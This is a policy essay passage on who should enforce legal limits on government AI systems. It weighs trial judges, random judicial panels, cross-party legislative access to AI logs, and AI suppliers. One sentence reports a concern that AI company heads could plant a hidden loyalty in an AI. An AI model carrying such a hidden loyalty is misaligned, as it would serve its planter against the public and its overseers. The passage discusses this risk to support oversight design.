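
Taking the power to lift a limit away from an officeholder gives that power to someone else. *Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical in which a single trial judge's ruling changes how every government AI system reads a statute. Even an honest judge could then spread an eccentric opinion across the whole state in a day, and a partisan one could paralyse a newly elected government. The article suggests sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. A party would then have to capture most of the courts instead of one.

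Legislatures are partisan too, and an opposition-controlled committee may leak a harmless log to embarrass the president. Forethought recommends giving information about powerful AI to legislators from all the main parties. A minority that could see the logs but not block orders would have less power to obstruct, though it could make a cover-up much harder.

AI suppliers are the least suitable sole enforcers of a limit. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are the people most likely to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI, and voters can't remove them. The Pentagon reasonably objected to letting Anthropic decide what its models would do in a war, but that objection would apply much less to a court, or to a statute that the Pentagon could not waive.
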